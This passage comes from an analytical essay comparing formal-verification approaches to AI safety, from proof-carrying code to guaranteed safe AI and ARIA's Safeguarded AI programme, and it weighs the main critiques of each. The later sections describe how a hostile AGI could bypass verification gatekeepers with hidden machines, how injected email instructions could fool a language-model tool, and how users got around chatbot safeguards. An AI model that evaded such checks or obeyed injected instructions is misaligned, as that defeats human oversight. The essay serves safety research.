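With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. To guarantee 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. These probabilities are minimums, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each verification easier, but it reduces the accumulated risk only if developers improve the world model between periods. With an unchanged ε, ten runs of 100 steps have the same minimum probability of staying safe as one run of 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that detect when the world model no longer fits events, and a backup system that can take over, because a self-driving car cannot simply switch off in traffic.

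### Where Meijer's proposal fits

The framework predates Meijer's article, so his place on the ladders has to be inferred from the two texts. His specifications, such as the ban on mailing private data outside the company, are hand-written rules for limited properties, so they rank at level 3. His verifier reaches level 9 when a solver or proof checker shows that no violation is possible. A code scanner that could miss a data flow would rank lower.

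Meijer uses tool descriptions in place of a world model. The taint rule depends little on them. It must hold whatever Michelle's inbox contains and whatever the summarizer writes, which resembles level 5. The file-deletion example, however, relies on a description of what delete_file does to a disk, which is a small world model. If experts have audited it, level 3 is the nearest match, although it contains no probabilities. Such a small model may be enough. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe consists only of the limits on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do.

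Their definition also requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Whether Meijer's proposal meets this requirement depends on how the policy is worded. "Put no private mail in a message to an outside address" concerns only the plan and the addresses in it, so accurate tool descriptions cover everything relevant. "Let nobody outside the company learn what the mail contains" also concerns a colleague who might forward the summary. The tool descriptions don't model colleagues, so the proposal fails under this wording.

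A narrow policy thus easily satisfies that part of the definition. But Dalrymple and colleagues also require the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. A company's rule about its own email domain doesn't do that. Meijer's proposal is best seen as a guaranteed safe component for narrow rules rather than a full guaranteed safe AI system.

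### The four proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals, again as an inference from their texts.

| Proposal | What is proved | Relative to what description | Who writes the specification | Who finds the proof | What harm is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | A program obeys rules on memory and similar resources | Rules for what each machine instruction does | The designer of the receiving system | The program's producer | Wrong or useless results from safe code |
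| Meijer's proposal | A plan obeys rules on data flow, money and permissions | Hand-written tool descriptions | The agent's operator, plus a specification of the user's request | The agent in principle, the host's tools in most examples | Misleading text, and effects missing from the tool descriptions |
| Provably safe systems | Software and devices meet their specifications | Formal models of the hardware and of an attacker's abilities | Humans with AI help, under standards that society agrees on | AI | Harm that no specification forbids, and machines outside the scheme |
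| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI's effects stay within limits, or exceed them with at most a stated probability | A world model | Ideally the public, with AI help in drafting | The verifier, probably with AI help | Harm that the specification permits or the world model misses |

The proposals differ most in which harms they try to cover. Meijer does not try to guarantee that Michelle's summary is true. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar problem of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on so many facts. They treat this as a research problem. Their examples extend to an AI that designs ways to stabilize the climate.

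All four approaches are designed so that people don't have to trust whoever writes the code or plan. In proof-carrying code, from 1996, the writer is an application's programmer, and in the later proposals it is an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to Meijer's proposal when they write that people can require even an inscrutable AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe.

The output also has to pass a check by a kernel, host, chip or verifier before it can take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with older plans to "box" an AI, which mostly restrict the channels through which it can act. They propose checking what the AI tries to send through those channels.

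Each proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, and the later proposals use AI to find them. This advantage doesn't extend to every guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues accept, because a statistical estimate may come with no short proof to check.

The three recent proposals also agree that tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that even a million miles without a mishap reveals little about a self-driving car if other drivers later change how they behave around such cars. Necula and Lee objected instead to the overhead of checking code while it runs.

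### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also set out to build guaranteed safe AI as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA lists the budget as £59 million on the main *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he has become the programme's technical adviser.

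In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme originally had two aims. The first was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was for this demonstration to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one organization to develop the machine-learning side of this system, but cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon arrive by default. ARIA instead put the money into an open-source toolkit that AI agents and people can use to write formal models and specifications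 and check proofs.

Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper also offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without it, and ARIA says rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The first applications are therefore in cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also inviting further proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Teams must state which attacks and assumptions their machine-checked proofs cover, and a separate "red team" then attacks the finished component. ARIA concedes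 in its call for these projects that other routes of attack remain and need other defences.

There is good evidence that the method can work on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems including a manned helicopter. Historically, the work needed for a proof has grown too fast as systems get larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

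The new projects are much closer to proof-carrying code and secure logins than to an AI whose effects on the world someone has modelled. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but those already under way will run to completion. Ammann still wants the toolkit to describe systems that combine software, physical processes and chance, including uncertainties whose odds are unknown, and eventually to serve fields such as energy grids and clinical trials.

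She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds better ways for people to audit them, and research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable. One question she leaves open is how much the usefulness of the AI agents doing this work will depend on whether they are aligned and reliable themselves.

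## Which criticisms apply to all four, and which only to some?

Most published criticism concerns provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI. Andrew Dickson wrote a long critique of both in 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a Python testing library, criticized them in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), as did Omohundro in online comments. This debate predates Meijer's article and hardly covers proof-carrying code, so the verdicts on Meijer's proposal and proof-carrying code, in the table and below, are inferences.

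| Objection | Proof-carrying code | Meijer's proposal | Provably safe systems | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specification may be wrong | Yes, but one short policy serves many programs | Yes, for each company's rules | Yes, for every harm it should prevent | Yes, for every harm it should prevent |
| A proof is about a model | Only a model of the processor | Descriptions of the tools | Models of devices and attackers | A model of the world |
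| Nobody can verify programs in general | No | Rarely | No, if people design for proof | No, if people design for proof |
| Proofs take too much labour | Much less than in 1996 | Little for proofs, more for rules | Less for software, still a lot for devices | Less for proofs, still a lot for world models |
| The worst dangers bypass the check | Outside its aim | Mostly outside its aim | Yes, seriously | Yes, though its defenders claim less |

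### When the specification is wrong

A proof can only show that a program meets a specification somebody wrote down. Meijer tells companies that they will have to formalize their business rules, because there is nothing else to check an agent against. In his example, a car dealer has a price list and a rule against selling below the floor price. To extend his example, suppose a customer accepts the floor price but persuades the chatbot to add ten years of free servicing. The solver compares combinations of customer, model and price, so it can't represent the free servicing, and the plan passes. The dealer can add a rule about servicing only after somebody has thought of the problem.

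A kernel's memory policy is easier to write, because the same few rules apply to every program and seldom change. But even an enthusiast for proof-carrying code sees a limit to what such policies can cover. Replying to Omohundro on the forum LessWrong, this commenter said that a program could carry a proof that it never overflows a buffer, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and that a proof of its complete behaviour also seemed possible. The commenter then asked how anyone could specify that a program will not send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof checker doesn't contain the code of every server on the internet. A rule that the program must affect nothing outside itself would work, but it would make most programs useless.

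People only need to understand the receiver's own system to write a policy that protects the receiver. Proof-carrying code is meant to do only that, so the commenter's example doesn't count against it. Meijer's policies also mostly protect the company that writes them. The company can restrict which outside services its agent calls, but it can't prove that the calls won't harm those services. Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect everybody, so the example counts most against their proposal.

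Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. For a particular use, it can state which conditions a system must never enter, and a separate specification can describe the job. In one arrangement, the verifier proves only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next two steps or so, not that the main AI is safe. AI could also help people find gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising consequences of it. Ammann adds that other approaches to AI safety have the same trouble putting human intentions into words.

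This is a good answer for a power grid, where a backup can take over. It helps Meijer less, because no backup controller can recall an email after a stranger has read it. Ammann also concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Meijer accepts nearly the same limit when he declines to certify text.

### When the world differs from the model

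In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars using a navigation system that engineers had checked with PropCheck, a formal verification tool. Such tools cover every permitted input, which no set of simulations can do. Dickson points out that this guarantee covered little of the mission. It ruled out errors in the system's internal design, but not a short circuit, a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, which means that perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

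Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about world models. He says that proving an AI safe relative to a model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann accepts that no model is perfect but says it doesn't have to be exact. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, even if it leaves a lot open. For instance, a model may imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the equipment is safe up to 60 (an invented limit), that is enough for a proof, without predicting the exact temperature or measuring every starting condition. She also relies on the run-time monitors and backup systems in the original proposal.

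The central disagreement is whether anyone can feasibly build models that are both sound and informative. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that they can "risible" and asked for a demonstration. A model that allows any temperature is sound, but no plan could pass a check against it. Whether people can make the limits tight enough to be useful will vary by field, and only building working systems will show where they can. Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor watches for signs that it isn't.

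The two sides disagree, for example, about how detailed a model is needed to check DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann thinks a much cruder model would be enough, one that tests each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on a human cell's surface to see whether any could get the virus into the cell. She admits that this check is beyond present abilities, and it would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss DNA sequences that do harm without infecting cells, such as those that code for a toxin.

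Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a secure machine would make only those. That is far more feasible, but it is less than their paper describes. In its terrorism scenario, the design software has to prove that its products are safe for humans. With a list, the proof would show only that the machine makes only the listed sequences, and the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

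He also defended the use of models in general by pointing to bridges. Engineers have tested the rules for building them and know where those rules apply, and a proof assistant such as Lean could certify that a new design follows the rules. That would be valuable, but people trust the rules because millions of bridges have stayed up, and nobody has comparable experience with a hostile AGI.

In Meijer's proposal, a gap between model and world can arise only if the tools don't do what their descriptions say or the interpreter doesn't run the plan faithfully. In its write-up of his World's Fair talk, AI Engineer gives the example of an interpreter that secretly deletes files whenever a plan reads one. A proof that the plan contains no deletions would still be valid, but the files would be deleted anyway. The objection still applies, but it is weaker here because testing a handful of tools is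 much easier than modelling a human body.

It can become serious again when a tool is a language model. The taint rule still holds whatever Michelle's summarizer writes. But suppose, as an invented example, that the company adds a tool that removes confidential details and allows the tool's output to leave the company. If the tool is a language model, it may miss a name or obey an instruction hidden in an email, and confidential details would get out even though the proof succeeded. A careful policy therefore shouldn't rely on a language model to turn private data into public data.

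Proof-carrying code has the smallest gap between model and reality, since its model describes only what a processor's instructions do. A faulty memory chip could still break the guarantee.

Dickson raises the related question of how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, since it might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann would attach cryptographic certificates and use tamper-resistant hardware, but Dickson doubts that even a thorough inspection could answer the question. It is hard to answer when governments or companies must rely on each other's machines. The problem hardly arises in proof-carrying code or in Meijer's scheme, because the host checks the same program it then runs.

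### Programs that nobody can verify

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Similar results cover almost any question about what programs do. Omohundro says people often raise this as an objection to verification. He replies that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because people can design the ones they use so that proofs are possible. The AI has to supply the proof, and a proof checker always finishes because it only goes through the steps it receives.

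Necula and Lee had already designed for proof in this way by allowing only forward branches in packet filters. Meijer's restricted workflow format serves the same purpose for agents. A workflow has a fixed number of steps, and taint analysis can mark each result only once, so the analysis always finishes, even if the steps form a loop. But it sometimes rejects a safe plan, such as one that mails out a summary that happens to contain nothing private.

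His Universalis programs are less clear-cut. Meijer says proving is automatic with Horn clauses, but Horn clauses with recursion and arithmetic can express any computation, so a solver may search forever on some of them. The host refuses any plan that the solver can't decide in time, so undecidability blocks some useful plans but doesn't let unsafe ones through.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks a neural network has far too many weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, for verification tools to handle. Tools that treat the weights as exact also miss the rounding errors of real computers. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. They would verify the AI's output before it takes effect, as Meijer would, and would not try to verify the network itself.

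This criticism applies more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to replace trained networks with readable code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and a safety scheme has to allow for that.

### The labour of proof

In 2024 and early 2025, advocates of formal verification were counting on AI to take over finding proofs soon. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. Ammann noted that AI's best score on a standard set of competition problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

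Later events have confirmed them. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, largely on their own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general-purpose tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalizing the theorem took 30 hours.

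The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job. It lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Han (2026) reported on 3 September, in the Chinese-language article *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, that an earlier team of 15 people had needed six years to formalize just one part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem. A researcher told Han that a complete formal proof was still a very long way off, but it arrived less than eight weeks later. Axiom says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents, which finished the job in 24 days and 43.1 million lines.

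These results benefit all four proposals by removing the old objection that machine-checkable proofs take too many years of expert work. Proofs still cost money. The 11-day Fermat run produced about six billion tokens of output, which would cost $240,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, though a proof about a three-step email workflow is tiny by comparison. Fernanda Graciolli and Nada Amin, one of the academics behind the implementation that Meijer recommends, conclude more generally in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification* that AI is removing the biggest barrier to verification by eliminating the cost of writing proofs.

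There is much less evidence about specifications. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem didn't have to work out what it meant, because its statement takes one line and Mathlib, the main Lean library, already contained a formal version. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved that same statement. When Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, it linked every Lean declaration to the passage it came from, as *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains. A car dealer has no such text to compare its rules with, because much of what it expects of a salesperson has never been written down.

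The two settings also differ in how easily mistakes are detected. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification, along with many minor ones such as missing assumptions. The proof checker exposes a missing assumption because the argument fails without it. But leaving a clause out of a safety policy makes the proof easier, and nobody gets a warning. Meijer's first file-deletion specification was missing a clause, so it accepted the destruction of a third file.

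Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI would probably help with finding proofs. He expected modelling and specification to be the hard parts, and thought AI would help substantially with those only once it was superintelligent, if at all. The mathematical results of 2026 don't test that view. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling too, but she doesn't want them to take it over completely, because a mistaken or misaligned AI could build its errors into the model. Somebody would still have to read and understand what the assistants write, which is manageable for a dozen office tools but much harder for a world model that covers everything relevant to a dangerous AI.

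### Dangers that never reach the check

A check has no effect on an AI that can bypass it. One LessWrong commenter told Omohundro that a hostile AGI could set up its own machines underground or off the planet and build whatever it needed. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were a potentially huge problem, and pointed out that a capable open model could already run on a $90 computer. His long-term design requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous. He suggested networks of sensors that provably report only a specified kind of violation, so that rivals could accept them, but said he didn't yet understand how this would play out.

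These admissions seriously weaken the claim in the subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". If some AIs can stay outside the scheme, it controls only those whose owners accept it, and the world needs another defence against the rest.

Ammann claims less for guaranteed safe AI. She doesn't present it as a solution to every risk, and she limits it to AI that is dangerous but not yet able to discover new physics by itself. She also expects much of its value to come from securing software, power grids and other infrastructure. Securing infrastructure partly answers the objection, because a server without exploitable bugs resists attack wherever the attacker's AI is running.

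Hatfield-Dodds finds this way of arguing frustrating because, in his view, advocates point to closed, well-understood fields to show that guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of general AI to show that they are urgent. The complaint is fair, because every restriction that makes a guarantee more believable also excludes some of the dangers it was meant to address. But both sides want formal verification as one safety method among several, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how much to expect from it.

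Hatfield-Dodds also warns that building AI that only gives advice won't keep people safe, because somebody will ask it for the best action as a series of tool calls and use a few lines of code to carry them out. Meijer's workflow is such a series of calls, and he proposes checking it before anything runs. That works wherever a host requires the check, but it doesn't stop people from running the same model without it.

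That limit is tolerable for an office agent. The stolen summary in Michelle's case has to leave through her company's own send_email tool, so checking that tool protects her whatever other people do with their agents, as long as her own agent has no unchecked way to send data out. A stranger's AI might still break into the mail server, but that threat exists whether or not the company uses agents, and other defences have to deal with it. Similarly, with proof-carrying code, a kernel benefits from checking packet filters even if attackers have other ways in.

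Meijer sometimes claims more than this. He told the audience of *Return of the Theorem* that treating AI as unsafe until proven safe is "the only way we as humans can survive". As a plan for human survival, his proposal faces the same objection as Tegmark and Omohundro's, and he has a weaker answer because he has no scheme for making everyone adopt the check.
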